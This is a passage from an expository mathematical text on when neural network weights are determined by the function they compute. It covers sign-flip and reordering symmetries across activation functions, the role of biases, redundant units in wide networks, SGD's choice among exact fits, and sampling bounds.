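where the ρ_i are positive and all different. Differentiating k times and setting t = 0 gives σ^(k)(0)·Σ c_i ρ_i^k = 0, where σ^(k) is the k-th derivative. For infinitely many k we can divide by σ^(k)(0), which leaves Σ c_i ρ_i^k = 0. For large k, the term with the largest ρ_i dwarfs the others, so its coefficient must be zero. We can then remove that term and repeat the argument.

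This doesn't work for hidden units with biases, because setting t = 0 gives the derivatives of σ at a different point for each unit. When biases are present, Albertini and Sontag require a stronger condition, the independence property. Sine meets the weaker condition but not the independence property. It is odd, and every odd-numbered derivative at zero is 1 or −1, so a sine network without biases is unique up to order and sign. The earlier rotation of sine units needed hidden biases, because sin(t) is the only sine unit with an incoming weight of 1 and no bias.

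### ReLU units without biases

If a ReLU network has no hidden biases, the boundary between each hidden unit's active and inactive regions passes through the origin. Doubling the input doubles every hidden value, so whether a unit is active depends only on the input's direction. With a single input, the only possible units up to scale are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so any network with more than two hidden units could compute the same function with two.

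Since ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|, we can write the whole network as

f(x) = ½Σ a_i w_i·x + ½Σ a_i|w_i·x| + c.

Reversing a unit leaves the second sum unchanged, because |−w_i·x| = |w_i·x|. Orientation affects only the first sum, through the vector Σ a_i w_i. For generic weights, the 2^m ways to orient m units all give different vectors, even though each vector has only d entries. But if Σ_F a_i w_i = 0 for some set F of units, reversing all the units in F changes neither the vector nor the function.

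For example,

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

At (2, 1), both sides equal 3, and at (2, −1), both equal 2. The incoming weight vectors sum to zero, so only the absolute values remain, and the function has the same value at x and −x. Each network's hidden values at x are the other's at −x.

With hidden biases, as we saw, reversal also leaves the constant Σ_F a_i b_i. If there is no output bias to supply it, this constant must be zero too. The earlier pair ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) fails this test, because its biases add up to −2. The following network passes:

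ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−2x) = ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(2x).

Both sides are 6 at x = 3 and 1 at x = 0.

### Flipping logistic units

The output bias matters most for the logistic function s(z), which we have also called the sigmoid. Since s(−z) = 1 − s(z),

a·s(z) = a − a·s(−z).

We can therefore flip a logistic unit, by negating its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, as long as we raise the output bias by a. To flip every unit in a set F, we raise it by Σ_F a_i. For example,

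2s(3x + 1) − s(x − 2) = −2s(−3x − 1) − s(x − 2) + 2.

Both sides are about 1.343 at x = 0. Shen lists the sigmoid as having no sign-flip symmetry, but notes that a bias can offset the constant that flipping the sign introduces.

With an output bias, logistic networks have the same symmetries as tanh networks, because s(z) = ½ + ½tanh(z/2). Replacing each logistic unit with a tanh unit only rescales the weights and changes the output bias, so Sussmann's theorem also applies to logistic networks. An irreducible logistic network with m hidden units has 2^m·m! settings of its parameters that compute the same function.

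Without an output bias, we can flip a set F of units only if their outgoing weights sum to zero (Σ_F a_i = 0), because each flip shifts the function by a constant. For example, 2s(3x + 1) tends to 0 as x goes to minus infinity, whereas its flipped version, −2s(−3x − 1), tends to −2. Suppose a network has three units, none of them redundant, with outgoing weights 2, −2 and 5. We can flip only the first two, and only together, so the network has 2·3! = 12 versions instead of the 48 it would have with an output bias. For generic weights, no set sums to zero, so we can only reorder the units.

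The following table gives the conditions for several activation functions. A flip negates the incoming weights and bias of every unit in F. For the clipped ReLU, it still negates the weights but changes a bias b to 1 − b.

| Activation | Identity | Outgoing weights | Condition with output bias | Condition without output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, sine | σ(−z) = −σ(z) | Negated | None | None |
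| Gaussian, e^(−z²) | σ(−z) = σ(z) | Unchanged | None | None |
| Logistic | σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) | Negated | None | Σ_F a_i = 0 |
| Clipped ReLU | σ(1 − z) = 1 − σ(z) | Negated | None | Σ_F a_i = 0 |
| ReLU, softplus, GELU, SiLU | σ(−z) = σ(z) − z | Unchanged | Σ_F a_i w_i = 0 | Σ_F a_i w_i = 0 and Σ_F a_i b_i = 0 |
| Exponential | σ(−z) = 1/σ(z) | – | No flip possible | No flip possible |

If there are several outputs, the conditions must hold for each output separately.

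### Units that are constant

As we saw for tanh, a unit with zero incoming weights contributes a constant, which an output bias can absorb. Theiss and colleagues list three kinds of redundancy that don't depend on the activation function: constant units, duplicate units, and groups of units whose contributions cancel.

Without an output bias, a network may need a constant unit. For example, computing tanh(x) + 1 then takes two tanh units, one of which supplies the constant 1. That unit can be 2tanh(0.549), 4tanh(0.255) or any other a·tanh(b) that equals 1, so it has a continuous family of equivalent settings even though the network is irreducible. Sussmann's theorem therefore requires either an output bias or a separate rule that excludes constant units.

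In a logistic network without an output bias, a constant unit can also supply the constant Σ_F a_i needed to flip the signs of any set F of the other units. This works even if the network has no hidden biases, because s(0) = ½, so a unit with zero incoming weights contributes a/2. For tanh, such a unit contributes nothing. Kohn and colleagues assume σ(0) = 0 for their polynomial networks, so a unit with zero incoming weights can be removed even though there is no output bias.

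### Uniqueness theorems with and without biases

For polynomial units, we can often find the weights first and then the biases. Suppose a network with two cubic units computes

f(x) = (x₁ + 1)³ + (x₂ − 2)³.

The terms of degree 3 are x₁³ + x₂³, which is the function of the same network without biases. We saw that two cubic units of this kind are unique up to order and scale, so these terms determine the incoming and outgoing weights. The terms of degree 2 are 3x₁² − 6x₂². Since a unit (x₁ + b)³ contributes 3bx₁², the biases are 1 and −2. The constant term of f is −7, and the hidden units contribute 1 − 8 = −7, so the output bias is zero.

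Usevich and colleagues call this approach truncation. In its simple form, it fails if two units have proportional incoming weights. In (x + 1)⁵ − (x − 1)⁵, for example, the degree-5 terms cancel, although neither unit is redundant. The constant-input device can handle this case. The two units have extended weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the unit that supplies the output bias has (0, 1). No two of these vectors are proportional, and at degree 5 they meet the Kruskal condition for three units.

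The device requires the bottom row of the extended matrix to be exactly (0, …, 0, 1), which a random matrix would never satisfy. A theorem about generic weights, which covers almost all bias-free networks, might therefore exclude every network that comes from one with biases. Usevich and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen for shallow networks. If almost every bias-free network with d + 1 inputs and m + 1 units is unique up to reordering and rescaling, the same is true of almost every network with biases, d inputs and m units.

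Their sufficient degree for n outputs then becomes

r ≥ (2(m + 1) − min(n, m + 1)) / min(m, d).

We can compare this with their bound for networks without biases:

| Inputs | Units | Outputs | Sufficient degree without biases | Sufficient degree with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | None | 5 |

In the last row, every unit without a bias is a multiple of x^r, so the two units merge at any degree. With biases, their curves have different centers, and degree 5 is enough to separate them. One bound on the degree that doesn't depend on the number of inputs is 2m − 1 without biases (given at least two inputs and two units) and 2m + 1 with them, where the difference of 2 comes from the extra unit.

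The theorem of Kohn and colleagues for generic polynomials covers only networks without biases. To include both hidden and output biases, they would need to show that the units are linearly independent together with the constant function 1. They prove this without the constant function for polynomials that don't pass through the origin. For a shallow network, that is enough to allow hidden biases but not an output bias, provided that no unit is constant. Allowing hidden biases raises the degree their bound requires for two units from 28 to 54.

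Some more general results also apply only to networks without biases. *Local Identifiability of Fully-Connected Feed-Forward Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (Vanelli and Hendrickx, 2024) covers networks of any depth with no biases and an analytic activation function with σ(0) = 0. It proves that for almost all such activation functions and almost all weights, the network is locally identifiable, meaning that no other weights sufficiently close to the original ones compute the same function. This rules out continuous changes that preserve the function, such as small rotations of the weights, but not reorderings of the hidden units or other distant alternatives.

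Their proof compares power series. If σ(t) = s₁t + s₂t² + …, the coefficient of x in aσ(wx) is as₁w, which involves only one coefficient of σ. With a hidden bias, it becomes

aw(s₁ + 2s₂b + 3s₃b² + …),

which involves all of them. Vanelli and Hendrickx need each coefficient of the network's function to depend on finitely many coefficients of σ, because this lets them show that local identifiability holds either almost always or never. One example is then enough to settle the matter, and they use σ(t) = e^t − 1. This example would fail if the network had both kinds of bias, since

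a(e^(wx + b) − 1) = (ae^b)e^(wx) − a,

and the output bias could absorb the last term, leaving only the product ae^b as before. The failure of this example doesn't mean that other activation functions would fail too, but it does mean that the proof needs a different one.

Fornasier and colleagues deal with biases by separating them from the weights. In their networks, every outgoing weight is 1 and every incoming weight vector has length 1. The matrix of second derivatives at an input x is then

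Σ σ″(w_i·x + b_i) w_i w_iᵀ.

In the network's matrix of second derivatives, the biases affect only the number multiplying each matrix w_i w_iᵀ. Fornasier and colleagues combine the second derivatives at many inputs to find the space that these matrices span, and recover each w_i from it, up to sign. They then look for the signs and biases. The signs are determined even for tanh, because flipping one would change an outgoing weight from 1 to −1. The biases must lie in a range where σ″ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, so that no two biases give the same second derivative. The range is about −0.6 to 0.6 for tanh and −1.5 to 1.5 for the sigmoid.

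### Thresholds and the origin of the inputs

For tanh, logistic and ReLU units, the incoming weights set the direction along which the unit's output changes, and the bias sets the threshold along that direction. The units tanh(x + 1) and tanh(x − 1) have the same incoming weight, but one changes sign at x = −1 and the other at x = 1. Someone who looked only at the incoming weights would mistake them for the same unit. A negative bias can also keep a ReLU unit at zero when its weighted sum is small, which helps suppress interference between features.

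If a ReLU unit has one input and w is positive, rescaling it gives

ReLU(wx + b) = wReLU(x + b/w),

so the unit switches on at x = −b/w. Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, start from this identity. They choose the thresholds in advance, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, set every incoming weight to 1 and add a linear term to the output. Any continuous function that bends only at those thresholds then has exactly one set of outgoing weights, which are the changes in its slope. Suppose the thresholds are ¼, ½ and ¾, and the function is 0 at x = 0 and ¼, then ¼ at ½ and ¾, and 0 again at 1. Its slopes are 0, 1, 0 and −1, so it equals

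ReLU(x − ¼) − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(x − ¾).

Even reordering is no longer possible here, because each unit has its own fixed threshold.

The value of a bias depends on where we put the origin of the inputs. If we record each input as x′ = x + s, the same unit has to compute

w·x + b = w·x′ + (b − w·s).

If we add a constant vector s to every input, a hidden unit with incoming weights w can compute the same values as before if its weights stay the same and its bias decreases by w·s. For example, the unit ReLU(0.5T − 10) switches on at 20 °C if T is a temperature in degrees Celsius. Converting to kelvins adds 273.15 to every temperature, so the unit becomes ReLU(0.5T′ − 146.575), which still switches on at 20 °C (293.15 K). Whether a unit needs a bias therefore depends partly on where the input scale places zero. A network with no hidden biases in degrees Celsius would need them in kelvins.

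Researchers often subtract the average input μ from all inputs before training. A unit's bias is then the value that enters its activation function at the average input. A bias of −3 means that the average input falls 3 short of the unit's threshold, whereas with raw inputs it means that an input of all zeros, which may never occur, falls 3 short.

Conventions that sort units by their biases, such as Shen's, depend on the origin too. For example, if two units have incoming weights 1 and 3 and biases 0 and −1, sorting by decreasing bias puts the unit with weight 1 first. If we subtract 1 from every input, the biases must become 1 and 2 to keep each unit's output the same for the same underlying input, and this reverses the order.

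## Networks with more hidden units than the function needs

Sussmann's theorem applies only to networks without redundant units, but people usually train networks wider than necessary because wider networks are easier to train. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), Şimşek, Ged and colleagues generated data with a network of 4 hidden units, then trained other networks from 50 random starting points to reproduce its function. With 5 hidden units, training found a perfect fit from only some starting points, but with 45 units it did so consistently.

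Any 45-unit network that computes exactly the same function as a 4-unit network is reducible, because 4 units are enough. The parameter settings of reducible networks have measure zero, but training can still lead to them. Farrugia-Roberts therefore argues that researchers should study these networks instead of dismissing them as rare exceptions.

### One spare tanh unit

The function 2tanh(3x + 1) needs only one tanh unit. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, describe three ways to compute such a function with one more unit than it needs:

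| Spare unit | Example | What can vary | Dimension with d inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero outgoing weight | 2tanh(3x + 1) + 0·tanh(5x − 2) | The spare unit's incoming weights and bias | d + 1 |
| Constant | 2tanh(3x + 1) + 4tanh(0·x + 1) − 3.05 | The spare unit's bias and outgoing weight, with the output bias compensating | 2 |
| Copy of the needed unit | 7tanh(3x + 1) − 5tanh(3x + 1) | How the outgoing weight of 2 is split | 1 |

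All three examples output about 1.52 at x = 0. Reordering the units and flipping their signs gives the remaining two-unit networks that compute this function.

These families can mislead someone who studies the units one at a time. In the first example, the unit tanh(5x − 2) responds to the input but has no effect on the output. In the third, deleting the second unit raises the output at x = 0 from 1.52 to 5.33. This makes the unit look important, although a network can compute the function without a second unit.

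### Joining the separate versions

The 2^m·m! versions of an irreducible tanh network are isolated points in the space of parameters, so we can't get from one to another by small changes that preserve the function. A spare unit makes this possible. Suppose the first unit contributes 2tanh(3x + 1) and the second is blank, meaning that its weights and bias are all zero. We can move the first unit's role to the second in three steps:

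1. Change the blank unit's incoming weight and bias gradually to 3 and 1. Its outgoing weight is still zero, so the output stays the same.
2. Lower the first unit's outgoing weight from 2 to 0 while raising the second's from 0 to 2. Halfway through, each unit contributes tanh(3x + 1).
3. Change the first unit's incoming weight and bias to zero.

To flip the unit's sign as well, we move the blank unit's incoming weight to −3, its bias to −1, and its outgoing weight to −2. With two needed units and one blank unit, we can swap the needed units in three such moves, using the blank unit as temporary storage.

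Şimşek and colleagues prove that one extra hidden unit is enough to connect all the reordered versions of the smallest network that fits the data. They study networks without biases and assume that this smallest network has r hidden units and is unique up to reordering, so it has r! versions. With r + 1 units, the exact fits they describe form one connected set made of flat pieces. The same is true of deeper networks if each hidden layer has at least one extra unit.

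If the function needs two units and the network has three, there are 12 flat pieces. In six of them, one unit has zero outgoing weight, and each piece corresponds to one of the 3! orderings of the two needed units and the spare one. In the other six, two units are copies of each other. Either needed unit can be the copied one, and the unit without a copy can be in any of three positions. Each piece meets two pieces of the other kind, and together the 12 pieces form a ring. If the function needs three units and the network has four, there are 60 pieces.

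Şimşek and colleagues prove that there are no other exact fits if the networks agree on every input, the activation function σ is smooth, σ(0) is not zero, and infinitely many even-numbered and infinitely many odd-numbered derivatives of σ at zero are nonzero. Units with large incoming weights dominate the high-order derivatives, and having both kinds of derivative lets us distinguish a unit from one with the opposite weights. The logistic function and softplus fail the condition on derivatives, and as we saw, flipping or reversing their units can produce further equivalent networks.

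To test their description, Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks with ten hidden units each on data from a network with four. The activation was the sum of softplus and a rescaled logistic function. All 50 networks reached an error below 10^(−16). Of their 500 hidden units, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero. Another 54 were in pairs whose units had the same incoming weights and canceled each other. The rest were copies of the original four units or belonged to larger groups that canceled. One could therefore merge or delete units after training until only the original four were left.

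### All the equivalent tanh networks

For tanh networks with biases, Farrugia-Roberts describes every equivalent network, however many spare units there are. Take the earlier example, f(x) = 2tanh(3x + 1) − tanh(x − 2), which needs two units. The following six-unit network also computes it:

| Unit | Contribution | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5tanh(3x + 1) | Combines with unit 2 to give 2tanh(3x + 1) |
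| 2 | 3tanh(−3x − 1) | Combines with unit 1 |
| 3 | −tanh(x − 2) | Gives the second needed term |
| 4 | 4tanh(7x) | Cancels unit 5 |
| 5 | −4tanh(7x) | Cancels unit 4 |
| 6 | 2tanh(0·x + 1) | Adds about 1.52, which an output bias of −1.52 cancels |

At x = 0 the network outputs about 2.487, as the two-unit version does. Farrugia-Roberts proves that each unit of any equivalent tanh network is likewise a copy of a needed unit (up to sign), a constant, or part of a group that cancels. A unit with zero outgoing weight counts as a canceling group of one.

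Any tanh network that computes f, whatever its width, must contain at least one copy of each needed unit, tanh(3x + 1) and tanh(x − 2), up to sign. Spare units do not let us replace these two with mixtures of them. However, a wide network can also contain any other tanh unit, so finding a unit there does not show that the function requires it. To find out whether it is required, we first have to remove the redundant units.

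Farrugia-Roberts also proves that a path of straight segments connects any two equivalent redundant networks of the same width, and that the function stays the same along the path. Seven segments are enough if the function needs at most half of the available units, as in the six-unit network above, where f needs only two. Four of the segments move outgoing weight between units that are copies of each other, or move constants into or out of the output bias. They alternate with three segments that change the incoming weights and biases of units with zero outgoing weight.

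### Spare ReLU units bring back rotations

Spare units cause more trouble in ReLU networks. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, two units with opposite incoming weights can compute a linear function. If we add two such pairs, we get

ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(−v·x) = (u + v)·x.

The function determines only the sum u + v, so we can choose u freely and adjust v to match. For example, these four networks all compute 2x₁:

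| u | v | Hidden values at (1, 2) | Output at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| (1, 5) | (1, −5) | 11, 0, 0, 9 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | (2, −3) | 6, 0, 0, 4 | 2 |

Every unit in the first network depends only on x₁, while every unit in the third depends mostly on x₂, although x₂ has no effect on the output. Two units are enough to compute the function, since 2ReLU(x₁) − 2ReLU(−x₁) = 2x₁, and if those two had no hidden biases, both would have to depend on x₁ alone. A spare tanh unit can also respond to irrelevant inputs, but the network still contains the units that the function needs, whereas the third ReLU network has no unit that depends on x₁ alone.

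With two outputs, a network of four ReLU units can have the same rotation problem as a linear network. To compute 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂, one network can use its two pairs of units to calculate x₁ and x₂, while another uses them to calculate x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Any two linearly independent combinations of x₁ and x₂ would work. Both networks need all four units, because at least two units have to share each boundary for their bends to cancel, and units that share a boundary vary only along one direction. Two independent outputs therefore require two pairs.

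Spare pairs can also affect the units of a nonlinear function. Replacing the unit ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(−x₁) removes the term x₁ from the function, because ReLU(x₁) = ReLU(−x₁) + x₁. Two spare pairs with u + v = (1, 0) can add it back. Four spare units therefore let us reverse any ReLU unit, even if the rest of the network would otherwise fix its orientation.

### When the training error distinguishes equivalent networks

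Weight settings that compute the same function have the same training error, but the error at nearby settings may differ, so training may reach some of them more often than others. Fukumizu and Amari consider a smaller network at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the training error. They split one of its units, with outgoing weight a, into two copies with outgoing weights λa and (1 − λ)a. The gradient of the error is zero for every λ, but not every λ gives a local minimum.

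To see why, we can move the copies' incoming weights apart, adding (1 − λ)δ to one and −λδ to the other. (Here δ and x also have an entry for the bias.) The first-order effects on the output cancel. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences between the network's output f(x) and the target y, it changes by about

½λ(1 − λ)δᵀDδ, where D = a Σ (f(x) − y)σ″(w·x + b)xxᵀ

and the sum runs over the training data. Suppose δᵀDδ is positive for every nonzero δ. Moving the copies apart then raises the error if λ is between 0 and 1, and lowers it if λ is outside that range.

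For the unit 2tanh(3x + 1), outgoing weights of 0.5 and 1.5 would then give a local minimum, whereas 7 and −5 would give a saddle point, from which some small changes reduce the error. This assumes that the smaller network's minimum curves upwards in every direction. If δᵀDδ is always negative, the two cases are reversed, and if it can have either sign, every split gives a saddle point. When minima and saddle points lie on the same line, training may move along the line for a long time before leaving it. Fukumizu and Amari suggest that this explains why the error sometimes stays flat for a while and then suddenly falls.

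Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to any number of copies in networks without biases. They find that splitting a unit at a nondegenerate local minimum always produces some saddle points, and that splitting one at a saddle point produces only saddle points. Widening a network can therefore make it possible to escape a bad local minimum.

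This distinction disappears if the smaller network fits the data perfectly. Every difference f(x) − y is then zero, so D is also zero. No equivalent network can have a lower error, and none has a gradient that would move training towards another. The network that training reaches depends on where training starts and the path it takes.

### Which exact fit training selects

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study this choice in a deliberately simple case. The target is a linear function, βθ·x, where θ has length 1 and β is positive. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the network is

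f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_i ReLU(w_i·x),

with no biases. Ordinary least squares could find the target directly, so the interest lies in which hidden units the network ends up with.

As before, we can split each ReLU into a linear part and an absolute value. In an exact fit, the linear parts must add up to the target and the absolute values must cancel. They can cancel only among units whose incoming weights lie on the same line through the origin, so each line needs at least two units. If no unit has zero incoming or outgoing weights, the possibilities depend on the width:

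- With two units, one must have a positive outgoing weight and point along θ, while the other has a negative outgoing weight and points along −θ. The network is unique up to reordering and rescaling.
- With three units, all of them must lie on the line through θ, but one can point the opposite way from what its outgoing weight would suggest.
- With four or more units, there are infinitely many choices of lines. For any angle between 0° and 90°, there is an exact fit in which every unit is that far from the direction it would have with two units.

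Tsikouras and colleagues train the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly picks one example from a fixed data set and slightly adjusts both layers' weights to reduce the error on it. If training started at any exact fit, the weights would never change, because the error on every example would be zero. But they prove that training from small enough random weights leads, with high probability, to a close approximation of the target by only one kind of fit. Every unit that starts with a positive outgoing weight ends up close to θ and every unit that starts with a negative one ends up close to −θ, so a wide network contains many near-copies of the same two units.

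The proof also assumes that the learning rate is very small, the data set is large enough, and the initial weights are similar in size. At least a quarter of the outgoing weights must be positive and at least a quarter negative, and no unit can initially point too far in the wrong direction.

### Why the units line up

At first the weights are so small that the network outputs almost nothing, so the error depends almost entirely on the target. Each unit's incoming weights change only on the half of the inputs where the unit is active, but this half contributes exactly as much as the other because the product (θ·x)x is the same for x and −x. On average, training therefore pulls every unit with a positive outgoing weight towards θ, whatever the unit's current direction, and every unit with a negative one towards −θ.

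Let A be the size of a unit's outgoing weight and B the component of its incoming weights in the direction of this pull. At each step, A increases by an amount proportional to B, and B increases by an amount proportional to A. Their average G = (A + B)/2 therefore grows exponentially, while H = (A − B)/2 shrinks. The part of the incoming weights perpendicular to θ hardly changes.

For example, suppose A = 1, B = 0 and the perpendicular part has length 1, so the unit starts at 90° to θ. Then G and H both start at 0.5. When G reaches 50, H has fallen to about 0.005, so A and B are both about 50. The perpendicular part is still about 1, so the unit is about 1° from θ.

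After the units line up, they continue to grow until the network fits the target. Tsikouras and colleagues show that the units stay aligned as they grow. Units on the same side help keep each other aligned, and units on opposite sides are rarely active on the same inputs, so they hardly affect each other.

The initial weights also determine how much each unit contributes. Among units whose outgoing weights have the same sign, the final values of |a_i| times the length of w_i are approximately proportional to the squares of their initial values of G. Suppose two such units have A = 1 and incoming weights of length 1. If one starts perpendicular to θ and the other at 60° to it, their initial values of G are 0.5 and 0.75, so their shares are about 31% and 69%. A different starting point would give different shares but the same function.

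A penalty on large weights would select the same two directions. If every unit is at an angle γ to its direction in the two-unit fit, the sum of |a_i| times the length of w_i is at least 1/cos γ times the minimum, so at 60° it is at least twice the minimum. But the penalty alone would not determine the shares. SGD determines both the directions and the shares, although the training error contains no such penalty.

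Methods that use only the function can't reveal this choice. One common method averages the outer product of the function's gradient with itself to find which input directions affect the output. Tsikouras and colleagues point out that this method gives the same answer for every exact fit, because they all have gradient βθ. It correctly identifies θ but doesn't show whether any hidden unit points along θ.

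### How far the result extends

In one run with two inputs and 1,000 hidden units, all the units first came within about 3° of θ or −θ at step 3,540, and the error fell below one millionth at step 6,440. Tsikouras and colleagues also trained networks with 20 inputs and widths of 4, 16 and 64, running each width 20 times. In every run, the units lined up before the network fit the target, and at each width at least half of the units' shares were within about 9% of the prediction.

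The size of the initial weights mattered most. The following table shows results for 16 units and 20 inputs after at most 15,000 steps. The angle is that of the worst-aligned unit, taking the median over 20 runs:

| Initial weights | Runs that fit the target | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0.7° |
| 5 times larger | 20 | 3.4° |
| 20 times larger | 0 | 12° |
| 100 times larger | 0 | 46° |
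| Xavier initialization | 0 | 105° |

Xavier initialization is a standard way to choose starting weights, so its failure here limits what we can conclude from the theorem about ordinary training. But the failed runs stopped before reaching an exact fit, so they do not show that larger initial weights lead to a different exact fit.

The shape of the input distribution mattered less. When Tsikouras and colleagues replaced the normal inputs with lighter-tailed uniform or heavier-tailed Laplace ones, every run still lined up and fit the target. Unequal variances caused more difficulty. Every run succeeded when the inputs varied most along θ, even when the largest variance was 1,000 times the smallest. But when the inputs varied least along θ, no run fit the target within 40,000 steps once the largest variance reached 10 times the smallest. With a tenth of the learning rate and 400,000 steps,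 14 of 20 runs succeeded at that ratio.

Noise in the training data can undo the alignment if training continues long enough. With noise a tenth as large as the signal, the largest angle was about 2° after 10,000 steps but 25° after 200,000, by which time the network had begun to fit the noise. The units' shares hardly changed.

Tsikouras and colleagues also tried targets of the form tanh(kθ·x)/k. The networks came close to the best linear approximation, and the initial weights still predicted the units' shares. The largest angles ranged from about 4° to 24°. A shallow ReLU network without biases can't compute these targets exactly, because the only odd functions it can compute are linear, so these experiments don't show which hidden units training would select when several different networks compute the same nonlinear function.

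## Limited data and nearly equal functions

The uniqueness theorems assume that two networks agree exactly on every input, or at least throughout a region. But someone who studies a trained network usually has only a finite set of inputs and outputs of limited precision. Networks that agree on such data can have quite different units, and even networks that nearly agree everywhere can have very different weights.

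### Two networks for XOR

XOR takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two ReLU networks that compute it are

A: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and

B: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden values, A | Hidden values, B | Output, A | Output, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
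| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

On binary inputs, the units in A detect "at least one" and "both", while the units in B detect "only the first" and "only the second". Neither network's hidden values can be calculated from the other's, because A has the same hidden values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where B's differ, and B has the same hidden values at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where A's differ. Each network needs both of its units, because a single ReLU unit can't compute XOR even on these four inputs.

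One query at (½, ½) is enough to tell the networks apart if that input is possible, but no test of the outputs can distinguish them if only binary inputs ever occur. The four binary inputs don't even determine the thresholds within A, since 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 3ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) also computes XOR on these inputs. This is expected because a network of this size has nine parameters and the four inputs give only four equations.

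### How many inputs are enough

For ReLU networks, no finite set of inputs works for every network. Consider

ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7) and ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.6).

Each function rises from 0 to 0.4 somewhere between x = 0 and x = 1, so the two agree at every whole number. If the samples were closer together, we could fit the same kind of ramp into a smaller gap.

Xia and Xu prove that this also happens with two or more inputs. For any finite set of inputs and any m of at least 2, they find two irreducible ReLU networks with m units that agree on the set but not everywhere. Their construction uses pairs of units such as

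ReLU(x₁ + εx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − εx₂).

Outside the wedge where |x₁| < ε|x₂|, the output doesn't depend on ε, because either both units are active and the output is 2x₁, or neither is and the output is 0. If every sample lies outside the wedge for both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, we can't use the samples to tell the two networks apart. But at (0, 1) the first network outputs 0.1 and the second outputs 0.05, and with outgoing weights of 1,000 they would output 100 and 50.

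A finite set of inputs can still be enough for one particular ReLU network. If no two of its m units share a boundary, Xia and Xu can choose (2m + 2)md inputs that distinguish its function from that of any other irreducible network with m units. They draw md lines, each crossing all m boundaries. The boundaries divide each line into m + 1 pieces, and two samples on each piece determine the function there. The bends lie where neighboring pieces meet, and a hyperplane is a boundary if it contains a bend from every line. Placing the samples correctly requires already knowing where the boundaries are, so the method can confirm a guess about a network but can't find its weights from scratch.

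For tanh and logistic networks, a single finite set works for all irreducible networks of a given width. Xia and Xu were the first to construct one, but its size grows exponentially with the number of units. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, need far fewer inputs. They prove that almost any 2P + 1 inputs are enough for tanh networks with P parameters:

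| Network | Parameters | One given ReLU network | All tanh networks, Xia and Xu | All tanh networks, Grohs and Trödler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 2 units | 9 | 24 | 464 | 19 |
| 10 inputs, 20 units | 241 | 8,400 | 3.1 × 10^16 | 483 |

The number 2P + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of networks has 2P parameters in total. We start with all pairs that compute different functions and, for each sample, discard the pairs that disagree on it. Because tanh is analytic, two tanh networks that differ anywhere differ at almost every input. Almost every choice of new sample therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one, and after 2P + 1 such samples no pairs are left. This argument fails for ReLU networks because two of them can differ in one region and agree throughout another, so a new sample may not eliminate any pairs.

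"Almost any" allows exceptions of measure zero, and these include many real data sets, such as those with binary inputs or images in which a corner pixel is always black. If an input is always zero, no number of samples can determine its weights.

We also need to know the network's width. Xia and Xu cite a theorem by Pinkus that n hidden units can fit any values at n different inputs if the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. A network with 484 units can therefore match all 483 samples and have any output we like at one further input, so the samples determine a 20-unit tanh network only among networks with 20 units.

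### Testing a given sample

Although no finite set of samples works for all ReLU networks, we can test whether a given set determines a given network locally, meaning that no small change to the weights, other than rescaling, preserves the outputs on those samples. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives such tests. As long as no unit switches on or off at any sample, the output is a linear function of the products of weights along each path through the network. In a shallow network with one output, these products are the entries of a_i w_i, along with a_i b_i and c. The coefficients of this linear function form a matrix with one row for each sample, and the samples locally determine the network if the matrix has rank m(d + 1) + 1. In a deeper network the products are not independent, so the paper gives a necessary condition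 and a slightly stronger sufficient one. A computer can check both by calculating matrix ranks.

For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) requires a rank of 5. The samples −1, 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 4 achieve this. The first determines the output bias, the next two determine the first unit, and the last two determine the second. The samples −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4 have a rank of only 4, because just one of them lies between the bends. The network

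ReLU(1.1x − 0.1) + ReLU(0.9x − 1.9)

agrees with the original at all five of these samples but outputs 2.1 instead of 2 at x = 2.

Passing the test doesn't rule out distant alternatives. The network

2ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(2 − x) − 3

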